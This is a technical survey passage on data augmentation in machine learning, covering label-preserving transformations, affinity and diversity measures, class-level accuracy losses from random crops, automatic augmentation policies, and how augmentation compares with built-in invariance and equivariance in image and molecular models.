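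The comparison also leaves out most other ways of varying the training tasks. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) points out that even if diffusion beats the standard methods, nobody has shown it to be the best use of limited data. Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion models need more than 100 times as much training computation as ordinary models to reach their best performance. Under the training settings that Ni and Prabhudesai used, though, using that much computation to repeat the text would not have helped ordinary models, because they stopped improving much earlier.

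## Whether copies must resemble real data and keep their labels

Copies with the wrong labels can mislead a model, however many there are. Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees gives an ordinary-looking 9 that still has the label "6". Recolouring a cat's fur purple in a photograph makes the picture unrealistic, but the label "cat" is still correct. Wrong labels and unrealistic copies have different consequences, although people often treat them as one problem because strong transformations can cause both.

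### What wrong labels do

Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of 6s and 9s, and the augmentation turns half the digits upside down. Half of the 9-shaped pictures then have the label 6. A model can't tell from the shape which label is correct, and collecting more digits doesn't help. If the augmentation turns only one digit in ten, 90% of the 9-shaped pictures have the label 9. A model that fits the data well will then correctly guess 9, but with a probability of 90% instead of nearly 100%. A small share of wrong labels can therefore leave accuracy almost unchanged while making the model less confident than it should be.

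*The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) proves in general that if some copies have the wrong label, a model that fits every copy perfectly must differ from the correct function.

Augmentation also multiplies existing labelling mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 photographs have wrong labels, making ten copies of each produces 200 mislabelled copies. All ten copies of a mislabelled photograph share the same mistake, so the extra copies don't help correct it. *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (2026) develops a theory for such data and concludes that augmentation increases uncertainty in learning and generalisation, whether or not the labels contain errors. But in earlier experiments that it reviews, a well-chosen augmentation could make training much more robust to wrong labels, though it helped little and sometimes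 did harm when the errors were semantic, such as confusions between similar classes.

### Affinity and diversity

To find out how realistic copies have to be, Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation*, defined two measures. Affinity is how closely augmented copies resemble real data, as judged by a model trained without augmentation:

affinity = accuracy on transformed validation pictures / accuracy on the same pictures untransformed

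If the model gets 90% of the ordinary pictures right and 72% of the transformed ones, affinity is 0.8. Diversity is how varied the copies are. More varied data should be harder to fit, so they measure it by the loss at the end of training:

diversity = training loss with augmentation / training loss without it

They tested 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and more than 220 on ImageNet. Neither measure predicted accuracy well by itself. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy without augmentation was 89.7%, several augmentations with an affinity below 0.83 raised it by more than two percentage points. One rotated half of the pictures by exactly 45 degrees, and another, Cutout, blanked out a square. When they increased the share of pictures rotated by 60 degrees from 10% to 90%, affinity fell steadily, while accuracy rose and then fell.

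The two measures together predicted accuracy much better than either did alone. At the same diversity, augmentations with higher affinity did better, and at the same affinity, higher diversity generally helped. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared augmentations in pairs and found that in 99.1% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet, the more accurate augmentation had higher affinity, higher diversity or both.

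This evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. If both measures were random numbers, 75% of pairs would pass the test. A pair also passes automatically if one augmentation has higher affinity and the other higher diversity, and *DivAug* (2021) found that one measure tends to fall as the other rises. The test does show that an augmentation that was worse on both measures almost never gave higher accuracy.

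Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2021), in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, studied methods that introduce artificial details into pictures, such as MixUp, which blends two pictures and their labels. They conclude that the common assumption that such details harm training is sometimes unfounded. Geiping and colleagues contrast this work with that of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, because it found that an augmentation's value can't be measured by how much it deforms the data distribution. The two results conflict less than this contrast suggests, since Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also found that affinity by itself is a poor predictor. Blended labels also cause a problem for diversity, which is measured by training loss. When a label is 60% "cat" and 40% "truck", even a perfect model has a training loss above zero, so diversity partly measures the labels.

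Affinity also can't distinguish a wrong label from an unfamiliar picture. A model trained on upright digits will call an upside-down 6 a 9, and a model trained on ordinary photographs may call a purple cat a frog. Both answers lower affinity. Training on purple cats can correct the photograph model, but training on upside-down 6s labelled "6" makes the digit model worse at recognising 9s.

Unrealistic copies may help because they force a network to learn more than one way of recognising a class. In the theory of *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025), a picture can contain several features that identify its class, such as a cat's face and its tail. If a network can classify its training pictures by faces alone, training does little to make it learn about tails. Random crops and Cutout, which covers part of a picture with a grey square, sometimes remove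 the face but are much less likely to remove both features, so the network has to learn about tails too. On this account, a copy doesn't have to look like a real photograph, as long as it shows enough of the cat to justify the label.

### Tests on corrupted and rotated pictures

Realism matters even less when the test pictures themselves differ from the training pictures. Geiping and colleagues took the models that they had trained on 48,000 CINIC-10 pictures and tested them on CIFAR-10, which differs slightly, and on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 pictures with common kinds of damage such as noise and blur. They again expressed each result as a multiple of the original 48,000 pictures, so 1 means no gain:

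| Online augmentation | Multiple on CIFAR-10 | Multiple on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| Random crops | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Horizontal flips and crops | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| Colour changes | 1.08 | 163 (extrapolated) |
| Blur | 1.40 | No amount is enough |
| TrivialAugment alone | 4.78 (extrapolated) | No amount is enough |
| TrivialAugment, flips and crops | 7.60 (extrapolated) | No amount is enough |

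"No amount is enough" means that unaugmented training would not reach the same accuracy with any number of CINIC-10 pictures, according to the fitted curve. This was true of TrivialAugment even when a single distorted copy replaced each original. The figure of 163 for colour changes is unreliable. With fixed copies instead of fresh ones, the multiple ranged from 3 to 191, and with four copies no amount was enough, which suggests the unaugmented curve is almost flat.

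On CIFAR-10-C, some copies were worth more than an unlimited supply of photographs from the same source as the originals. Substitutes for those photographs couldn't do that, so the extra-data view must be widened to include copies that supply examples from outside the source. Realistic copies don't supply such examples. Flips and crops together were worth nearly four times the data on CINIC-10, but on damaged pictures they made models only as accurate as unaugmented training on 12,000 originals.

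Part of the advantage of strong augmentation probably comes from training on distortions that also appear in the test. TrivialAugment changes brightness and contrast, for example, and so do some of the distortions in CIFAR-10-C. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) avoids this problem by basing its conclusions about robustness on a second classifier, trained without the augmentations that resemble its test conditions. Geiping and colleagues didn't make such a comparison. However, random changes of perspective also beat any amount of real data in their experiment, even though CIFAR-10-C has no perspective distortion. Changing the perspective of a small picture does blur it slightly, though, and CIFAR-10-C includes blurred pictures.

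Their other test used completely unrealistic copies. They took one picture from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, rotated it by random angles, and trained a model to identify which of the ten pictures had been rotated. They then added horizontal flips and random crops to the training. No rotation of these pictures can produce a mirror image or a shifted crop, so none of these copies could occur in the test set. They still reduced the test error, and crops reduced it far more than flips. Crops were especially useful when the test used rotations of other CIFAR-10 pictures and the model had to name the class of an object it had never seen.

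These copies can't have stood in for missing examples, because the source never produces anything like them. They more likely helped by regularising the model and by making it learn more than one feature of each picture. The labels still made sense, because a mirrored copy of one of the ten pictures resembles that picture more than the other nine. The experiment shows that copies can help without being realistic, but not that they can help when their labels are wrong. Its task is also much narrower than most, with only ten underlying pictures.

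### Classes that lose accuracy

A transformation can preserve labels in one class and destroy them in another. Training on ImageNet commonly uses random crops that keep as little as 8% of a picture's area and are then enlarged to full size. Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with different minimum crop areas, from 100% down to 8%, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Average accuracy rose as the minimum decreased, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so each fall amounts to about 11 pictures.

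The results ruled out, with 99% confidence, any accuracy gain from cropping for 2.6% of the 1,000 classes, whereas chance would account for at most about 1%. The share was 0.7% for a vision transformer and zero for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, so the harm depends on the architecture as well as the class.

The losses can carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a new final layer to iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with 10,000 classes. Using random crops in the ImageNet training lowered accuracy on one of those classes from 70% to 30%.

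They tested six trained networks on crops of different sizes to see how much of a picture each class needs. On average, the networks began to fail when a crop kept less than about 30% of the picture. For some classes 8% was enough, while for others accuracy began to fall at about 50%. Wrong labels can't explain everything, though, because weight decay, which doesn't alter any pictures, failed to improve accuracy in 15.3% of classes by the same test with ResNet-50.

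Many of the apparent losses also come from problems with ImageNet's labels. ImageNet gives each picture one label, even if it shows several objects or if two classes mean nearly the same thing. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, repeated the analysis with labels that human annotators had reassessed, and counted a prediction as correct if it matched any plausible label. For the 50 classes that strong cropping had hurt most, the average fall in accuracy shrank from 5% to 1%. The number of classes that lost more than 4% fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11%. As cropping got stronger, accuracy on barn spiders fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but under the reassessed labels it was highest with the strongest cropping.

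They then sorted the confusions that strong cropping made worse:

| Type of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Classes that are nearly the same | 16% | "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

Cropping can make a model confuse a bath towel with a pillow by leaving only a patch of fabric in the image. This is a real mistake, unlike calling a sunglass "sunglasses", which is hardly one. A crop of a graduate may contain only the mortarboard (the flat cap) but keep the label "academic gown", which teaches the model to predict a gown from a cap alone.

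### Milder crops for the right classes

Balestriero and colleagues tried to protect the classes that cropping harmed by cropping only the classes that benefited from it, but accuracy on the harmed classes still fell. Kirichenko and colleagues explain why using the example of cars and wheels. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel, so the model learns to label wheels as cars. Accuracy on the class "wheel" then falls even if the images of wheels are left uncropped, so cropping cars less is the better remedy.

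They therefore looked for classes that models wrongly predicted much more often after strong cropping. For each of these, they chose the crop strength that gave the fewest mistakes in total, counting both the pictures of that class that the model missed and the other pictures that it wrongly assigned to it. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Crop policy | All classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 classes |
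|---|---|---|---|
| Strong crops for every class (minimum 8%) | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Mild crops for every class (minimum 60%) | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| No random crops for the affected classes | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Adjusted crops for 10 over-predicted classes | 76.70% | 54.99% | 77.84% |
| Adjusted crops for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

Adjusting 50 classes raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.4 percentage points and lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 points. The gain was almost half of that from using mild crops for every class, and the loss in overall accuracy was a twentieth as large. Removing crops from the affected classes made them much worse, as expected from the explanation with cars and wheels. In a small vision transformer, adjusting ten classes raised accuracy on the affected ones from 52.3% to 55.5%. Kirichenko and colleagues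 appear to have chosen the classes and strengths using the same validation pictures on which they measured accuracy, so the gains on new pictures may be somewhat smaller.

### Choosing transformations automatically

Adjusting crops by hand requires training several models, and a full policy may include a dozen other operations. AutoAugment, an influential early method, used reinforcement learning to search for good combinations and strengths of operations. RandAugment reduced the search to two numbers, how many operations to apply and how strongly, and TrivialAugment eliminated the search. Recent methods mostly adjust the augmentation while the model trains.

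Christensen, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Ctrl-A*, do this with almost the same ratio as affinity. They pause training at intervals, apply each operation to the validation pictures at increasing strengths, and divide the resulting accuracy by the accuracy on unaltered pictures. Unlike with affinity, the model has already trained on augmented copies. Each operation may then go up to the strength at which the ratio falls to a target. With a target of 0.9 and an accuracy of 80% on unaltered pictures, for example, rotations may go up to the angle at which accuracy is 72%. The target also changes during training, falling to allow stronger augmentation if the training loss is too low compared with the validation loss, which suggests overfitting.

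The method needs little extra computation and gives competitive accuracy on four standard image datasets. But it counts the original label as correct for every transformed picture. If cropping has taught a model to call a lone wheel a car, the model will do well on cropped cars, and the method may then allow even stronger crops. Christensen and colleagues also found that a common way of training on CIFAR-10 can hide differences between augmentation methods, so small differences in published results may mean little.

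Other methods choose the augmentation separately for each picture. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (2025) adjusts it to a score of the picture's complexity, and reaches 78.31% accuracy on ImageNet with ResNet-50. *ActiveAugment* (2026) generates candidate copies during training and selects among them by how informative they are and how far they move the model's internal representation of the picture. These scores describe the model's response to a copy, so they don't show that the copy's label is correct.

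Most automatic methods can only choose from a fixed list of operations. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) criticises this restriction and uses a language model to design transformations instead. *ForAug* (2025) also goes beyond such lists, by composing new images under controlled conditions. In tests with ten models and five existing sets of augmentations, these images helped consistently when the existing augmentation was weak or moderate. When it was strong, larger models gained more. The value of a new transformation therefore depends on the augmentation already in use.

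### Checking labels, classes and strength

The simplest way to find wrong labels is to look at the copies, as Yaeger and colleagues did with their distorted characters in 1996. *ScienceJudge* (2026) alters scientific claims so that each contains one known type of error, then checks by hand whether the alteration did only that. Of 100 altered claims, 94 were clearly valid. Three of the four methods of alteration produced 24 valid claims out of 25 and the fourth produced 22, a difference of only two claims. Even if all 100 copies had been valid, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, so it makes sense to check mainly the strongest transformations and the classes that are easy to confuse.

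Showing the same copies to people and to a model trained without augmentation helps to distinguish copies with wrong labels from those that are only unfamiliar to the model. If people recognise a copy easily and the model doesn't, the copy may be useful for training. If people can't recognise it either, or would give it a different label, the transformation is too strong.

Letting a model do all the checking is riskier. *ADAPT* (2025), a method for detecting malware, keeps a copy only if the current model's prediction matches the original label. In its experiments, stronger augmentation changed more predictions, and filtering prevents these changes from adding errors as training continues. But a changed prediction doesn't prove the label is wrong, so the filter discards correctly labelled copies that the model misclassifies, which may be the most useful ones. It also keeps mislabelled copies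 if the model predicts the same wrong label.

A less drastic option is to keep doubtful copies but make their labels less certain. For example, a crop showing a tenth of a cat might be labelled 70% "cat", with the remaining 30% spread over other classes. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) sets this percentage using data on human vision and the accuracy of another model. The approach allows stronger transformations without making the model's confidence less accurate, but it is useful mainly when one type of transformation dominates, and most modern policies combine many.

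Looking at copies won't reveal every confusion they cause, so measuring accuracy by class also helps. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing, for each class, the pictures each model misses and the pictures it wrongly assigns to it. With 50 test pictures per class and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error for one class is about seven percentage points, so a small fall in one class may be due to chance. A consistent shift from one particular class to another is more informative.

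The best strength also falls as a data set grows, because more examples reduce the variance but not the bias from unrealistic copies. In the earlier one-feature model, where the correct weight was 1 and the labels contained random error with variance 4, the expected squared error with n examples is lowest when the added noise has variance 4/n. The best noise variance is 0.1 with 40 examples and 0.01 with 400. Real augmentations won't follow this formula exactly, but the falling exchange rate of TrivialAugment on large data sets fits this pattern.

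A strength chosen on a small part of the data may therefore be too high for the full data set. AutoAugment has this weakness because it runs its search on a small substitute task to save computation. It is safer to use the small task only to narrow the options, then compare a few strengths on the full data set and repeat the comparison after adding many new examples. Strength can also change within a single run. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that switching augmentation off at the right point in training could improve accuracy and save time, since the model then finishes training on unaltered pictures.

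## Whether a built-in symmetry makes augmentation unnecessary

Engineers can build a network that always gives a picture and its mirror image the same output. Adding mirrored copies to this network's training data has no effect, because each copy produces the same loss and the same parameter update as its original. If flips helped ordinary networks only by teaching them this invariance, an invariant network trained on the originals alone should be as accurate as an ordinary one trained with flips.

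### Three ways to build in an invariance

Prediction averaging runs one network on every copy of an input and averages the outputs. A picture and its mirror image have the same two copies, so they get the same average. The network also trains on this averaged output, unlike the kernel methods discussed earlier, which averaged only after training. The number of runs equals the size of the group, so the method takes little computation for flips but generally can't be exact when rotations by every angle are included.

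Canonicalisation puts every input into a standard pose before the network processes it. For flips, the rule could be to mirror any picture whose right half is brighter than its left. The network then receives the same version whichever way round the picture was, and it needs to run only once. But when the two halves are almost equally bright, changing a few pixels can flip the whole picture and change the output abruptly.

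Constrained layers build the symmetry into the weights. A model that uses only the brightness of a picture's two halves is invariant to flips if it gives both halves the same weight. A convolutional network can pair each filter with a mirrored copy that shares its weights. Mirroring the picture then mirrors the two filters' outputs and swaps them, so averaging over positions and within each pair gives the same result for both pictures.

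### Flips built in or learned from copies

Geiping and colleagues built three invariant networks from ResNet-18, one of each kind, with equal numbers of basic parameters, and trained them on subsets of CINIC-10 without augmentation. These networks were more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-18 trained without flips. On small and medium-sized training sets, though, an ordinary ResNet-18 trained with random flips was more accurate than the invariant networks. All three caught up with it as the number of original images grew.

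For flips, this rules out the simplest form of the invariance view. Invariance improved accuracy, but with few originals it accounted for only part of the gain. The regularisation view explains the rest better, because a regulariser typically helps most when examples are scarce. Geiping and colleagues attribute the difference to augmentation's tendency to lead training to flat minima, but the evidence for this is only correlational. The extra-data view doesn't easily explain the difference, because the network with prediction averaging also trained on both versions of every picture.

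The two methods do differ in what they penalise. For squared loss, the earlier formula for linear models extends to any network:

average loss over copies = loss of the averaged prediction + variance of the predictions across copies

Augmentation minimises the left-hand side, whereas prediction averaging minimises only the first term on the right. Suppose the correct output is 1, and a network outputs 0.6 for a picture and 1.4 for its mirror image. The averaged prediction is 1, so its loss is zero, but the average loss over the two copies is 0.16. Augmentation therefore requires the network to be right on each copy separately, which makes chance features of the training set harder to fit. This may explain part of the gap between the two methods, although Geiping and colleagues didn't test it.

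A small experiment shows that a network's average output over transformed copies of an example can be right even when its outputs for individual copies are wrong. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, used points in a ring, with labels that alternate with the angle so that rotating a point by 1/n of a full turn leaves its label unchanged. A network trained on the averaged output for all n rotated copies did well when the test also averaged over them, but failed to reach 80% accuracy when tested on the original point alone. Adly calls this training method augmentation, but ordinary augmentation averages the losses rather than the outputs, so the failure doesn't show that ordinary augmentation would do badly.

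### Transformations that are hard to build in

Exact invariance is risky if the symmetry is only approximate. A network that is invariant to half-turns cannot tell a 6 from a 9, but one trained with occasional half-turns still can. Adly also tested a network with the wrong symmetry built in, using rotations by 0.7 times the correct angle. It did worse than a network with no built-in symmetry.

Crops are even less suitable. If a model had to give the same output for a photograph and all its crops, any two photographs that shared a crop would get the same output. For example, a photograph of a bird and one of a truck could both contain the same patch of plain blue sky. A model trained with augmentation can treat that patch as ambiguous and still classify the full photographs correctly.

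Crops were also worth more than flips in Geiping and colleagues' measurements of exchange rates. Their comparison with invariant networks therefore covers only a small part of the usual benefit of image augmentation. Even a perfect replacement for flips would not provide the gains from crops and colour changes.

### When the output should change with the input

In some tasks, the output should change along with the input. If a molecule turns by 90 degrees, its energy stays the same, but the forces on its atoms turn by 90 degrees too. A model f is equivariant if, for every transformation g in the group,

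f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the output stays the same when the input is transformed. Augmentation for an equivariant task has to transform the target as well as the input. For example, if the task is to predict the forces in a molecule, rotating the molecule means rotating the forces too.

Equivariance can greatly reduce the number of weights in a layer. A linear layer that turns a row of d pixels into d outputs normally has d² weights. If shifting the pixels cyclically must shift the outputs by the same amount, the d weights for one output determine all the other weights.

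Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested how much building in a symmetry helps with large amounts of data and computation. They compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, an equivariant network of similar design, on simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. Given the objects' positions at two moments, each network had to predict their positions at the next. The physics doesn't change if the whole scene is rotated, shifted or reflected, as long as the direction of gravity changes with it.

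One set of experiments fixed the training computation at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of distinct data from 2 million to 200 billion tokens, each token being one triangular face of an object. With little data, the equivariant network was much more accurate than the unaugmented transformer. Augmentation closed this gap when training made thousands of passes through the data. It made no difference when training made only one pass, presumably because every example was already new.

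An advantage in computation remained. With practically unlimited data and between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant network's loss was about half that of the ordinary transformer. If C is the number of operations, the fitted curves are

ordinary transformer: loss ≈ 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant transformer: loss ≈ 0.14 / C^0.236

Under these formulas, the ordinary transformer's loss is 2.3 times as high at the bottom of the range and 1.8 times as high at the top. The uncertainty is large enough, however, that the ratio may be constant. The ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss.

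This advantage may be much smaller in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but two models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time, and their equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. They also tested only one task, using at most about a millionth of the compute used for the largest language models of the time.

The results for little data differ from those for flips, where augmentation beat built-in invariance rather than matching it. The tasks and symmetry groups differ too much to tell why. Other comparisons also disagree. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) cites one that found no advantage for equivariant networks in image classification, and another in which they clearly beat augmented networks at segmenting spherical images. In the second, larger models and data sets helped the augmented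 networks but did not close the gap.

### AlphaFold 3 and random rotations

AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, is the best-known system to replace built-in symmetry with augmentation. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, had an equivariant architecture. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a new module that works directly on atomic coordinates. The team randomly rotated and shifted these coordinates and used no equivariant processing. They found that the architecture did not need built-in symmetry, and left it out to simplify the design.

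Removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module also affected the system's accuracy only modestly. AlphaFold 3 differs from AlphaFold 2 in many other ways, so its higher accuracy isn't evidence that random rotations work better than built-in symmetry. But its results do show that a system can reach very high accuracy without an equivariant module for the coordinates.

Several other transformer-based systems for molecules and materials have since taken the same approach. According to *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), the main reason is that augmentation performs similarly to built-in symmetry in large generative tasks, with simpler code and less computation.

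### Newer comparisons in molecular modelling

In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) use the equation for the loss over copies to work out how much accuracy these systems lose because their symmetry is only approximate. They rotate a molecule, run the network, rotate the output back and measure how much the results vary between rotations. This variance, divided by the total loss, is the share of the loss that comes from imperfect symmetry.

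The share fell quickly in all three tasks Shen and colleagues studied. For forces on atoms, it fell to about 0.1% within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. For reconstructing noisy molecules, it fell from 80% to about 2% in the same period, then rose to between 5% and 10% by 50,000 steps because the rest of the loss fell faster. For generating protein structures, it was at most about 6% after a million steps. Equivariant networks can be 10 to 100 times slower, so they conclude that ordinary networks may reach a lower loss in the same computing time.

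However, this share measures only what an ordinary network would gain from averaging its predictions over all rotations. It doesn't show whether an equivariant network would also make better predictions on average.

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* suggests that this second advantage is large. Its authors trained four types of network on up to 34 million molecules and fitted a power law between loss and computation for each. The last column follows from the fitted exponents:

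| Network | How it handles rotation | Exponent | Fall in loss with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message-passing network | No built-in symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Equivariant vectors | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed equivariant features | 0.403 | 60% |

The networks with built-in symmetry also improved faster when the researchers measured training time instead of operations. Averaging the ordinary network's predictions over rotations lowered its loss by a constant factor but did not change the exponent. With augmentation and 100 passes over 1% of the data, the ordinary network still fell further behind eSEN as computation increased.

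These networks differ in more than symmetry, though. eSEN's exponent improved when its features became more detailed, even though the less detailed version was already equivariant. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, makes a similar point about NequIP, a network that predicts energies and forces. Versions of NequIP with directional features learned faster from additional data than a version with only rotation-invariant features, although all of them respected rotational symmetry. Both the symmetry of a network's output and the way it represents directions internally therefore matter.

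*Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison by using the same architecture and settings for both methods. The equivariant version gives each atom its own standard orientation, while the augmented version gives all the atoms in a molecule the same random orientation. On QM9, a dataset of small molecules, the equivariant version's error fell faster as the training set grew, but the augmented version was sometimes more accurate with little data. Geiping and colleagues' flips also had their advantage when data were scarce, so this pattern may not be limited to images.

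The most recent results favour augmentation in practice. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained a network, the Point-Edge Transformer, with random rotations. It predicted several properties, including the electron density of molecules, at least as accurately as published reference models, and took less computation to run. Larger versions were more accurate and closer to exact equivariance, and the remaining equivariance error had little effect on most physical quantities. However, *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) found that larger transformers trained with augmentation did worse than smaller ones, though their training budget was limited.

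Abbott and colleagues also identify a weakness of many equivariant networks. The computation needed for exact equivariance rises steeply with the amount of angular detail in the features, so designers usually limit that detail. The team trained the equivariant network MACE on one 64-atom structure of a gold crystal and tested it on 99 others. For quantities with more angular detail than its features, MACE often did no better than predicting zero. A version with enough detail succeeded, so the problem was the limit on detail rather than equivariance itself.

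### Exact invariance needs the whole group

Training on transformed copies can bring a network very close to symmetry, but exact symmetry is much harder to reach this way. For finite groups, Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that no set of transformations smaller than the full group can guarantee exact invariance if the function space is rich enough. Their proof covers methods that average a function over a set of transformations, which for projection estimators is the same as training on the copies.

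Suppose a function outputs 1 for an upright picture and 0 for the same picture after one, two or three quarter-turns. Averaging the function over all four rotations gives ¼ for every version of the picture. Averaging over only three gives ⅓ for three versions and 0 for the fourth, so the result still depends on the rotation. If a space contains functions like this one, the average must include all four rotations to make every function in the space invariant.

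A simpler space of functions may need fewer transformations. Suppose the inputs are points in the plane and the function is a weighted sum of the two coordinates. A half-turn about the origin reverses the function's sign, so averaging its values at the original and rotated points always gives zero. This average is therefore also invariant to quarter-turns.

Most of the statistical benefit comes from roughly the first r/r_inv random transformations, or about 33 reorderings for polynomials of degree 10 in five variables. Exact invariance, by contrast, requires all 120 reorderings, because each one turns x₂x₃²x₄³x₅⁴ into a different term, and omitting any of them leaves a term out of the average.

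The theorem treats the learning method as a fixed black box, so the only way to promote symmetry is to choose which transformed copies to give it. Tahmasebi and colleagues point out that methods that use the structure of the group can avoid this limit. For instance, 20 numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, far too many to average over, but sorting the numbers first makes any function of them exactly invariant to their order.
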